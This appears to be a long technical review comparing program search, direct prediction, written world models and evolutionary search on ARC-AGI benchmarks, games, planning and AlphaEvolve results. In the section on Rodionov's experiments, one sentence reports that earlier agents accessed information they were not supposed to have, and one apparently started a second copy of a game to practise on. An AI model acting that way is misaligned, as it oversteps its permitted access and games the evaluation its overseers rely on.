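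Their system also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. ARC Prize publishes only about a thousand training puzzles, far fewer than a network of this size would normally need, and few of them resemble the harder combinations in ARC-AGI-2. Synthetic puzzles let a network practise many more rules before the competition. Vahdati and colleagues say the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%, and take this as a sign that the systems still depend on having seen similar material.

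Programs are useful for generating training examples. For instance, running a hole-filling program on 10,000 random drawings produces 10,000 inputs with correct outputs, without manual labeling. A network trained on these examples can then answer puzzles without writing a program, so the programs are used only in training.

It is hard to say how many of NVARC's points came from the synthetic puzzles, because test-time training, the model and the extra components also contributed. A later result suggests that a network can score fairly close to NVARC without the synthetic puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data and altered copies of it. One such network solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, and eight together solved about 22%. However, Cognizant could draw on another year of published methods,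 and its headline result is on public puzzles.

### Evolving programs in Python and English

Several groups continued to work on program search during 2025. In SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a language model writes candidate programs and revises the better ones, and the system then trains the model on the records of that search. SOAR doesn't need a hand-made language or a collection of human solutions. A failed program can still be useful for training. The row-by-row program from earlier is wrong for the hole-filling puzzle, but it correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the outputs it produces.

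ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR, an open system that writes programs, reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues write in their technical report that performance improved "by up to 52%", which would be a gain rather than a score and is probably a slip. A score of 52% is close to the ARChitects' winning score, though SOAR achieved it a year later and on different puzzles.

Eric Pang's system also evolves Python programs, and it saves useful code in a library. If a function such as `flood_from_edge` helps with one puzzle, later programs can call it without the model having to write it again. The library gives some of the advantage of a domain-specific language, but nobody has to choose the functions in advance.

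Berman evolved Python programs in 2024, then switched to English instructions for ARC-AGI-2. A language model proposes instructions such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and another model call applies them to the example inputs. The system counts how many outputs or cells are correct, then has the model revise the best instructions separately and in combination. Berman reported a score of 29.4%, and Das and colleagues got 26.6% when they ran his system on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

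English instructions are more flexible than code, since they can refer to "the odd one out" without defining it. But they are not explicit structure in the sense used here, because only a language model can carry them out, and it may do so differently each time. In Berman's system, only the comparison between the predicted and correct example grids remains explicit.

### Small networks with no program

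The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, uses no programs or instructions. It is a neural network with only seven million parameters that stores its current answer and a set of internal values that serve as working notes. At each of up to 16 steps, it updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then updates the answer. On the hole-filling puzzle, an early answer might wrongly colour the open notch, and a later step could correct it.

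The model solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and has no pretraining. It fits a new network to each puzzle by looking for the most compact description of the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. It solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

Neural networks can also solve many of the puzzles with little computing power. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small network from scratch that solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It cost 67 cents for all 400 puzzles, or less than a fifth of a cent each. Cognizant's researchers set out to train a network to guide an evolutionary search towards the correct grid. The search worked less well than hoped, but the network they had built to supply candidate answers solved about 76% of the public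 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by itself. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

These networks have knowledge of the task built into them. Cognizant's network, for example, preserves the grid's two-dimensional layout. But nobody can extract that knowledge and run it as a program.

### A hand-made language gains eight points

The system that Das and colleagues presented in April 2026 is the best recent case for a hand-made language. It works in four stages:

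1. Ordinary code finds the objects in each grid and records their colours, sizes, positions and holes. A language model helps with ambiguous shapes.
2. Another model looks for any of the 22 operations that might explain the change from input to output, such as filling a cavity.
3. The system keeps operations that recur across the examples and pass its checks.
4. It turns them into a hint, such as "fill every enclosed cavity of the blue object with yellow", and gives this to the model Grok-4 along with the puzzle.

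Grok-4 alone scored 16.0% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the full system, which combines hints with voting, scored 24.4%. In the ablations, a single answer from the model without hints scored 15.0%. Adding hints raised this to 20.5%, while sampling several answers and taking a majority vote on each cell raised it to 17.5%. The hints added more than the voting did and required fewer repeated calls, although Das and colleagues do not report costs in dollars. They acknowledge that the hints also brought extra preprocessing and context, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

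Combining this system with Berman's raised the score to 30.8%, more than either reached alone. The hand-made language helped most with puzzles involving cavities, structured fills and symmetry, while Berman's English instructions succeeded more often on puzzles that required a new way of grouping objects. This fits the 2024 finding by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues that different methods suit different kinds of puzzle.

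However, Grok-4 usually produces the answer using the hint, and the explicit part seldom does so by itself. The researchers, from CoreThink AI and Stanford University, designed the 22 operations after studying 100 training puzzles, and they had to make a different set for another visual benchmark. By the time the paper appeared, newer models had passed its score without such help.

### Commercial models overtake the systems around them

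In late 2025 the highest scores came from software built around commercial models. Poetiq, a start-up, published a harness in which a model repeatedly writes code, tests it on the examples and revises it. ARC Prize verified that the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle, so each additional puzzle solved cost about $131. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the price. Johan Land's system, also built around commercial models, combined several approaches and later reached 72.9%.

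The lead was gone by February 2026, when Vahdati and colleagues listed Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% for $13.62 per puzzle. It scored well above Poetiq's 54% at less than half the cost and without an outside harness. In July, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also used no outside harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the model above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and calls its cost per task negligible. OpenAI's own table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

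The cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 had already fallen about 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 for OpenAI's o3 in its most expensive setting in late 2024 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. Vahdati and colleagues caution that most of this saving came from running fewer attempts in parallel, so it overstates how much more efficient the models became.

| System | Explicit program? | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
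|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024) | No | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% | – |
| SOAR | Yes, in Python | ARC-AGI-1, public | Up to 52% | – |
| Cognizant's small network | No | ARC-AGI-1, public | About 76% | – |
| NVARC | No | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Das and colleagues | Partly, as hints | ARC-AGI-2, public | 24.4% | – |
| Berman (2025), as rerun by Das and colleagues | No, English instructions | ARC-AGI-2, public | 26.6% | – |
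| Gemini 3 Pro | No | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 |
| Land's system | Partly | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 72.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | No | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 92.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | ARC-AGI-2, according to OpenAI | 95.0% | – |

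Scores from different test sets are not directly comparable. Anyone can download the public puzzles, so a model may have trained on them. The 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 are unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so some may have leaked. The 120 private puzzles are used only in the competition, where entries run offline, so commercial models reached through the internet cannot be tested on them. NVARC's 24% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.5% therefore come from different puzzles.

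Sources label NVARC's scores inconsistently. NVIDIA calls NVARC's 24.03% a public-leaderboard score, while ARC Prize lists it as a private result. Das and colleagues give NVARC 27.6% in a table of public-set scores. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the public standings during a contest come from the semi-private puzzles, which may explain both discrepancies.

The budgets differ just as much. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a limit of $50 for 120 puzzles in the competition, or about 42 cents each. Poetiq's harness would have spent the full $50 by the end of its second puzzle. The target in the 2026 competition, the last to use ARC-AGI-2, is 85% on the private set under such limits, with all code published. The results, which ARC Prize scheduled for 4 December 2026, should provide a fairer test of whether open systems have kept up and whether the best ones write programs.

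### Have the models seen the puzzles before?

Chollet and colleagues found evidence that commercial models have learned the ARC format. Their test prompts give the grids as plain digits and mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colours ARC uses for those digits on screen. The model must therefore have learned the colour mapping in training.

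This doesn't show that the model had seen the test answers, because it could have learned the colours from the many public web pages that discuss the puzzles. But the public and hidden puzzles are similar, so practising on the public ones helps with the hidden ones even if none of the hidden ones leak. Chollet and colleagues believe such practice raised the models' scores, but can't say by how much or whether the developers did it deliberately.

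Prior knowledge also helps program search, because a model trained on thousands of ARC solutions will write better ARC programs. Such knowledge therefore makes high scores less impressive, but it doesn't clearly favour either program search or end-to-end models.

How much a system's score drops from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 seems to depend at least as much on the particular model as on whether it writes programs. In a survey by Vahdati and colleagues, program synthesis, neurosymbolic systems and neural networks all scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2, and they argue that no method has a special ability to handle new combinations of rules. The competition winners' scores dropped by a similar factor, from 53.5% to 24.0%. But the Tiny Recursive Model's score dropped more than fivefold, from 45% to 8%, while Gemini 3 Deep Think's dropped only from about 96% to 84.6%.

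### Did program search lose?

Models that answer directly now solve more ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than any published system that writes programs, and they cost less than the harnesses that briefly beat them. Direct prediction also beat writing programs in an experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that used the same model for both.

Those results are compatible with the gain that Das and colleagues reported, because the two systems used programs differently. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues required a program that produced the whole answer, whereas Das and colleagues gave Grok-4 operations as hints that it could ignore. Grok-4 was also much weaker at these puzzles, so it had more room to improve. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same hints would still help a model that already solves 90%.

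ARC Prize instead interprets all the 2025 winners as doing a kind of program search. It calls the common element a refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution and uses feedback to improve it slightly. Poetiq's harness revises code this way, and Berman's revises English. Chollet and colleagues also include test-time training, because they regard a network's weights as a program that training refines. They extend the idea to a reasoning model's written thoughts, in which the model can propose a rule, reject it because one cell contradicts it, and try another.

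Some evidence suggests that newer models' reasoning does resemble program search. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues found passages in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning in which it rejected a candidate rule and went back to check particular cells. Greenblatt needed outside software to test GPT-4o's guesses against the examples, but newer models can do much of that checking in their own text.

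A program here means something one can run and inspect apart from the network, and most of the winning systems no longer produce one. If the definition also included weights, English instructions and chains of thought, almost any successful system would confirm that program search works. The procedure of guessing, checking and revising remains in use, but a user who wants a readable rule still has to ask for it and accept a lower score.

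Programs still have a smaller role in solving puzzles that direct prediction misses. In the experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, they solved seven such puzzles. A system that tried both methods could solve those seven too if it could tell which answer to trust, but checking whether a program fits the examples is too weak a test for that.

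## Do agents that write code to understand an environment beat agents that act directly?

An ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start, but in a game with unknown rules, an agent has to act to learn anything, and every experiment uses a move.

A language model agent can act in an environment in two ways. It can look at the current state and choose each action itself, or it can write a program, called a world model, that predicts what each action will do. With a world model, the agent tests sequences of actions in the program and carries out only the best sequence in the environment.

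Suppose a game shows a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 7, a player in cell 0 and a flag in cell 7. There are two unlabelled buttons. Button A moves the player three cells to the right, button B moves it one cell to the left, and a move that would leave the corridor does nothing. The agent is not given these rules.

An agent that acts directly might press A and land on 3, then press B and land on 2. It presses A again and reaches 5. Pressing A once more does nothing, so the agent concludes there isn't enough room. It then presses B to reach 4 and A to reach 7, using six actions in total.

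An agent that writes a program might start with the same two presses. Its first draft adds 3 for button A and subtracts 1 for button B, which fits both recorded moves. A search with this draft suggests A, A, B, passing through cells 5, 8 and 7. The first press works as predicted, but the second leaves the player on 5. The agent abandons the plan and corrects the program:

```python
def step(position, button):
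    new = position + 3 if button == "A" else position - 1
    return new if 0 <= new <= 7 else position
```

The search now returns B, A, and the player reaches the flag, also after six actions, so the program saved no actions on this level. It could help on a later level with a longer corridor, locked doors and guards, because the agent could test thousands of sequences without making a real move. The last line also contains a guess, since the agent has never tried to leave the corridor on the left.

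### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this kind of learning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the benchmark has 135 turn-based game environments, and people have solved all of them without instructions. Each environment has several levels. ARC Prize published 25 environments and kept the others for testing.

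The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the agent's actions on each completed level with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline for the corridor were five actions, the shortest possible solution, an agent that took six would score (5/6)², or about 69%. One that took 50 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. Reasoning and calculation don't count as actions, so the scoring ought to favour written world models, which let an agent replace real moves with simulated ones.

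Sources describe the human baseline differently. The Decoder reported at launch that it was the second-best of ten first-time players, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as the median among players who completed the level, which is an easier standard to meet. Either way, an ordinary player scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

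When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their attempts. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but didn't work out the general rule. Others assumed that the rules of a familiar game applied, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use on the next. Requiring agents to write a program that reproduces every recorded move might expose such mistakes.

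### The Duck wins by writing Python

ARC Prize's 2026 competition has a track for these games, again without internet access. A 2025 contest on three private preview games gives a rough baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists the winner, StochasticGoose, at 12.58% and the runner-up at 6.71%.

The first milestone prize of the 2026 competition closed on 30 June. First place went to The Duck, by Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and works in a live Python session:

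1. The software loads the game state into Python variables. The model can also view the board as an image or as text, and zoom in on regions.
2. The model reasons about the game and writes a short piece of code, for example to measure the distance between two objects.
3. It runs the code, takes an action and looks at the result.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history.

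Second-placed Reki and third-placed forge don't let the model write code. Both show pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B, a slightly larger open model, and ask it which action to take next. Reki's model returns one to four actions at a time and updates its written reflections roughly every ten steps. Reki's software also has fixed rules for exploratory clicks, such as trying small, unusually coloured shapes first and giving up on a type of object that never responds.

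The ranking is only weak evidence that writing code helps. The Duck uses a different language model from the other two, and ARC Prize announced the results without scores, so the margin could be tiny. Tufa Labs itself credits better base models and the ability to use images as well as text.

Tufa Labs also found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse, and forge's best run had all its optional components switched off. Similarly, in AlphaProof Nexus, a simple loop could solve the same problems as a more elaborate prover. Hand-crafted help can also be too specific. In a test with Duke University, which The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar environment but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

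The deadline for a second milestone prize was 30 September, and ARC Prize scheduled the final results for 4 December 2026. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the first eligible agent to score 100% will win a $700,000 grand prize.

### A 37-point difference from memory

Commercial models improved far faster than the early scores suggested. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's official test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of harness and 99.9% with another.

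ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines the two harnesses by what the model retains. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. On the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

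In the corridor game, a model might work out in its private reasoning that button A needs three free cells. If it writes only "A: no effect" in its notes, it may have to rediscover the rule. Keeping the reasoning preserves the rule without adding a simulator, a search procedure or a checker.

ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra show how large the effect of memory is at each level of reasoning effort:

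| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 96.7% with memory at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% without memory at the highest setting. Each run with memory was also cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The Astra score comparable to Sol's is 62.7%.

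François Chollet told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are reported clearly. The Provider Adapter score is arguably closer to the performance a customer would get, while the Standard score is better for comparing models.

Astra seems to build something like a world model in its notes. In one game it recorded an ordered plan for two coloured mechanisms as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2`, which ARC Prize describes as algebraic shorthand that the model made up as it played. But this shorthand, like the English instructions in Berman's ARC-AGI-2 system, doesn't count as explicit structure. Astra chose its actions directly and, with memory, still used fewer of them than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

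ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find its way around. It later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. So a model that can act directly may still write a world model when it has the tools. But a score of 99.9% is already possible without those tools, so ARC-AGI-3 has almost no room left to show a benefit from them.

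### The same agent with and without a world model

The most careful test of written world models comes from a researcher who had built an agent around them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) presented an agent that wrote a Python model of each game, checked it against past observations, simplified it and used it to plan. The results were promising, but they didn't reveal which of these steps mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* *ARC-AGI-3?*, therefore compared four versions of a simpler agent on the 25 public games:

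- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The program version must also maintain a Python simulator and a planner.
- The simplified version receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The checked version also gets templates and programs that replay every recorded attempt. The simulator must reproduce each 64 × 64 grid exactly, cell by cell.

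All four run on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and can write and run Python. The text version can use a short script at any time but doesn't have to maintain a simulator, so the experiment tests the value of a lasting world model rather than the value of code in general.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Checked | Token cost of checked version relative to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
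| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 | 3.4 times |

Requiring agents to write a program lowered their scores by up to 7.7 points in three of the four settings where Rodionov tested this requirement. Writing a simulator takes effort that could go into playing, and a plan based on a wrong simulator can waste moves. Simplifying the program recovered most or all of the loss with GPT-5.5 but made the weakest agent worse, perhaps because that agent kept rewriting a program it hadn't yet got right.

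The checked version scored highest every time, beating text alone by 2 to 13 points. Exact replay can expose a detail the agent has overlooked, such as a counter at the edge of the screen. But the checked version also received templates and a fixed program layout, which may explain some of its advantage.

A user with a limited budget would usually do better to raise the model's reasoning effort than to add a checked world model. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised the text version's score by 13.7 points and used 8% more tokens. Adding a checked world model at high effort raised the score by 6.8 points and more than tripled token use.

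With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text-only version completed all 183 levels in 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The version with a checked model also completed every level, in 7,758 actions.

Each version played each game only once, and luck can affect scores a lot. On one game, the checked version scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort but 85.9 at high effort. Rodionov attributes this to tunnel vision, where the agent sticks with a wrong idea. Small differences in the table, such as the 1.7 points between the simplified and checked versions in the fourth row, could easily be due to chance.

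GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so their training data may include material about the games. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked internet searches. In earlier experiments without these precautions, one agent gained access to information it wasn't supposed to have, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to practise on.

GPT-5.6 Sol's different scores on the 25 public games suggest that access to ordinary coding tools may matter more than a formal world model:

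| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings for memory | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's text version, with Python and saved files | 96.0% |
| Rodionov's checked world model | 98.8% |

The jump from 38.3% to 96.0% is large, but it can't be attributed to Python alone. Rodionov's agent also kept files between turns, was prompted after repeated failures to consider what it had missed, and could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. Running it without Python would show how much code contributed.

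Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says the model reached 99.95% in the Strands harness, where it searched a log of the game and wrote its own shell and Python scripts. This is Strands' own figure, so it's not directly comparable with the 30.2% from ARC Prize's official test.

### Games and plans with known rules

ARC-AGI-3 makes an agent discover the rules, which is the hardest part of writing a world model. Board and card games avoid much of this difficulty because their rules are already written down.

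In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave a language model a game's rules in English and some records of play. The model wrote a Python version of the game, and the system tested it against the records and had the model fix mistakes. Monte Carlo tree search, a standard search method, then chose moves by playing out many continuations in the program. For games with hidden information, the model also wrote a function to estimate what a player can't see, such as an opponent's cards.

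The researchers tested ten games, five of which had hidden information. Four of the ten were invented for the study, which makes it less likely that either agent was relying on remembered strategy. In nine games, the program-based agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. But the program-based agent also used a search algorithm, which depended on an accurate program, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the program from the value of looking ahead.

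In classical planning, people go further and supply the complete world model. A planning task, written in a formal language called PDDL, lists the possible actions, when each is allowed and what it changes. For a delivery robot, "unload" might require the parcel to be on board and the robot to be at the right address. The system then has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, which gets difficult as the number of objects grows.

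In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write several heuristics in Python for each kind of task. A heuristic is a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. In the delivery example, it might count the undelivered parcels and add the distance to each address. The researchers tried the heuristics on training tasks and kept the best one for each kind of task. The planner then used it to decide which states to explore first.

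These heuristics solved many more unseen tasks than the best general-purpose heuristics, even though the planner was written in unoptimised Python and the competing planners in fast C++. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner only applies permitted actions. A language model that writes a plan directly may include actions that aren't permitted.

The same three researchers tested direct planning in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong symbolic planner. Earlier language models were bad at this, so the gap closed quickly. But when the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "parcel" with arbitrary symbols, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all did worse. Renaming doesn't change the logic a symbolic planner searches, because the planner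 uses names only as labels.

GPT-5's result also provides little information about cost, since LAMA runs on an ordinary processor. Nor does matching LAMA show that GPT-5 would match a planner with a custom heuristic. The fairest next test would have a current model write plans for a set of tasks and, separately, write a heuristic for the same tasks, with equal spending on each.

### A robot that plans with symbols

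Robot tasks require an agent to carry out its plan, either physically or in a simulator. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University (2026) compared such models with a neurosymbolic system on a simulated version of the Towers of Hanoi. The robot has to move a stack one block at a time without placing a larger block on a smaller one.

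The neurosymbolic system used a PDDL planner to decide which block goes where and a learned controller to move the arm. The end-to-end models were versions of π0, an open robot model, fine-tuned for the task.

| System | Three blocks | Four blocks, not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosymbolic system | 95% | 78% |
| Best vision-language-action model | 34% | No successes |

Training the end-to-end models took nearly 100 times as much energy. This is the clearest case among these comparisons of explicit structure both improving success and reducing training energy.

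The shortest solution takes seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If every move were equally likely to fail, a 34% success rate over seven moves would mean about 86% per move, and about one run in ten would succeed over 15. No four-block run succeeded, which suggests that the end-to-end models also had trouble with the order of the moves. The planner works out that order from the rules.

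However, the task suits the planner extremely well, because its rules are exact and never change, and a few symbols can describe every position. A general robot model has to spread its capacity over many kinds of movement, and most household jobs don't come with a complete set of rules. The study also tested only one family of open models in simulation, so it doesn't show how a stronger model or a real robot would do. The energy comparison includes fine-tuning a network for one structured task, and a future model that needed no fine-tuning would avoid that energy use.

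### When is a world model worth writing?

The program-based agents did best when they could see the whole state, the rules stayed fixed and simulation took little compute. Chess-like games meet all three conditions, but most real environments fail at least one.

If part of the state is hidden, a program can reproduce the entire record and still be wrong. Suppose a door in the corridor game opens after the player has pressed B four times, and the screen shows no counter. A program in which the door never opens will fit every record with fewer than four presses. The agent has to hypothesize a hidden counter before it can write one, and replaying the record won't reveal the error until the door has opened. In a card game, the existence of hidden cards is known, but the search has to consider many possible hands, and the quality of its moves depends on how accurate those guesses are.

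Changing rules cause a different problem, because a program that was once correct may produce useless plans without indicating any uncertainty. An agent can limit the damage by comparing each result with its prediction and abandoning the plan at the first mismatch. That works in a game where one wrong move lowers the score slightly. It helps much less when a robot is carrying something breakable, because the first mismatch may be the breakage. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't seriously test how agents handle changing rules, because its games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges.

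Simulation also has to be faster than trying things for real. A Python program can calculate thousands of moves on a small grid almost instantly, but an accurate simulation of cloth or flowing water may take longer than the movement it predicts. The Tufts system avoids this by simulating only which block sits on which and leaving the physics to a neural network. This works only if the simple description includes everything that matters. If a block slips and falls, the planner's description becomes wrong, and the robot needs some way to notice and plan again.

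## Does evolutionary program search beat plain sampling from a model?

In algorithm discovery, people want the program itself or its output, whereas an agent in a game writes a program to help it choose moves. A developer can ask a language model for many programs and keep the best, or build an evolutionary search that shows the model its earlier programs. Evolutionary search has produced the best-known results, but they don't show how much the search added to what the model could do alone.

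### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, uses the same basic loop:

```text
pool = [starting program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = choose programs from pool, favouring high scores
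    child   = model(task + parents + their scores)
    result  = run(child)
    if result is valid:
        add child to pool with its score
return the best program in pool
```

Plain sampling has no pool. The model gets the same prompt every time, and the developer keeps the program with the highest score.

Suppose the task is to fit five non-overlapping circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The starting program puts five circles of radius 0.1 in a row and scores 0.5.

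1. In the first generation, the model proposes three programs. One puts a circle of radius 0.25 in each corner and a fifth of the same size in the middle. These overlap, so the program fails. Another uses five cells of a 3 × 3 grid, with radii of 1/6, and scores 0.833. The last also puts four circles in the corners and one in the middle, but shrinks all five equally until they just touch, at a radius of 0.207. It scores 1.036.
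2. In the second generation, the prompt contains the two valid programs and their scores. The model keeps the better layout but lets the middle circle be smaller than the others. The corner circles grow back to 0.25, the middle one shrinks to 0.104, and the score rises to 1.104.

FunSearch evolves only one short function inside a human-written program. One task was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. The fixed part of the program adds points one at a time, and the evolved function determines which point to try next. FunSearch keeps its programs in several pools, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others, which stops the search from getting stuck on one idea.

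FunSearch used about a million samples from a fast, fairly weak model. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found one that large. It also found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest standard test set, this rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% more for the usual "best fit" rule.

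The researchers could also improve the search by reading the programs it produced. In a problem related to cap sets, they noticed that an evolved function treated certain groups of coordinates alike. They restricted the next search to solutions with that symmetry, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The bound had been 2.2180 before FunSearch.

### What AlphaEvolve found

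AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, uses stronger models, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report results in mathematics and in Google's own computing:

| Task | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 |
| Equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (the kissing number) | 592 | 593 |
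| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square | 2.634 | 2.63586 |
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Google's existing rule | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average |

On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and improved it on about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be optimal. The improvements can be very small, such as about 0.07% on the 26-circle packing problem.

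The matrix result matters because one can cut large matrices into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying it at five levels takes 48<sup>5</sup>, or about 255 million, multiplications. The earlier 49-multiplication method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, takes about 282 million. AlphaEvolve's algorithm is less useful for matrices of real numbers because it uses complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

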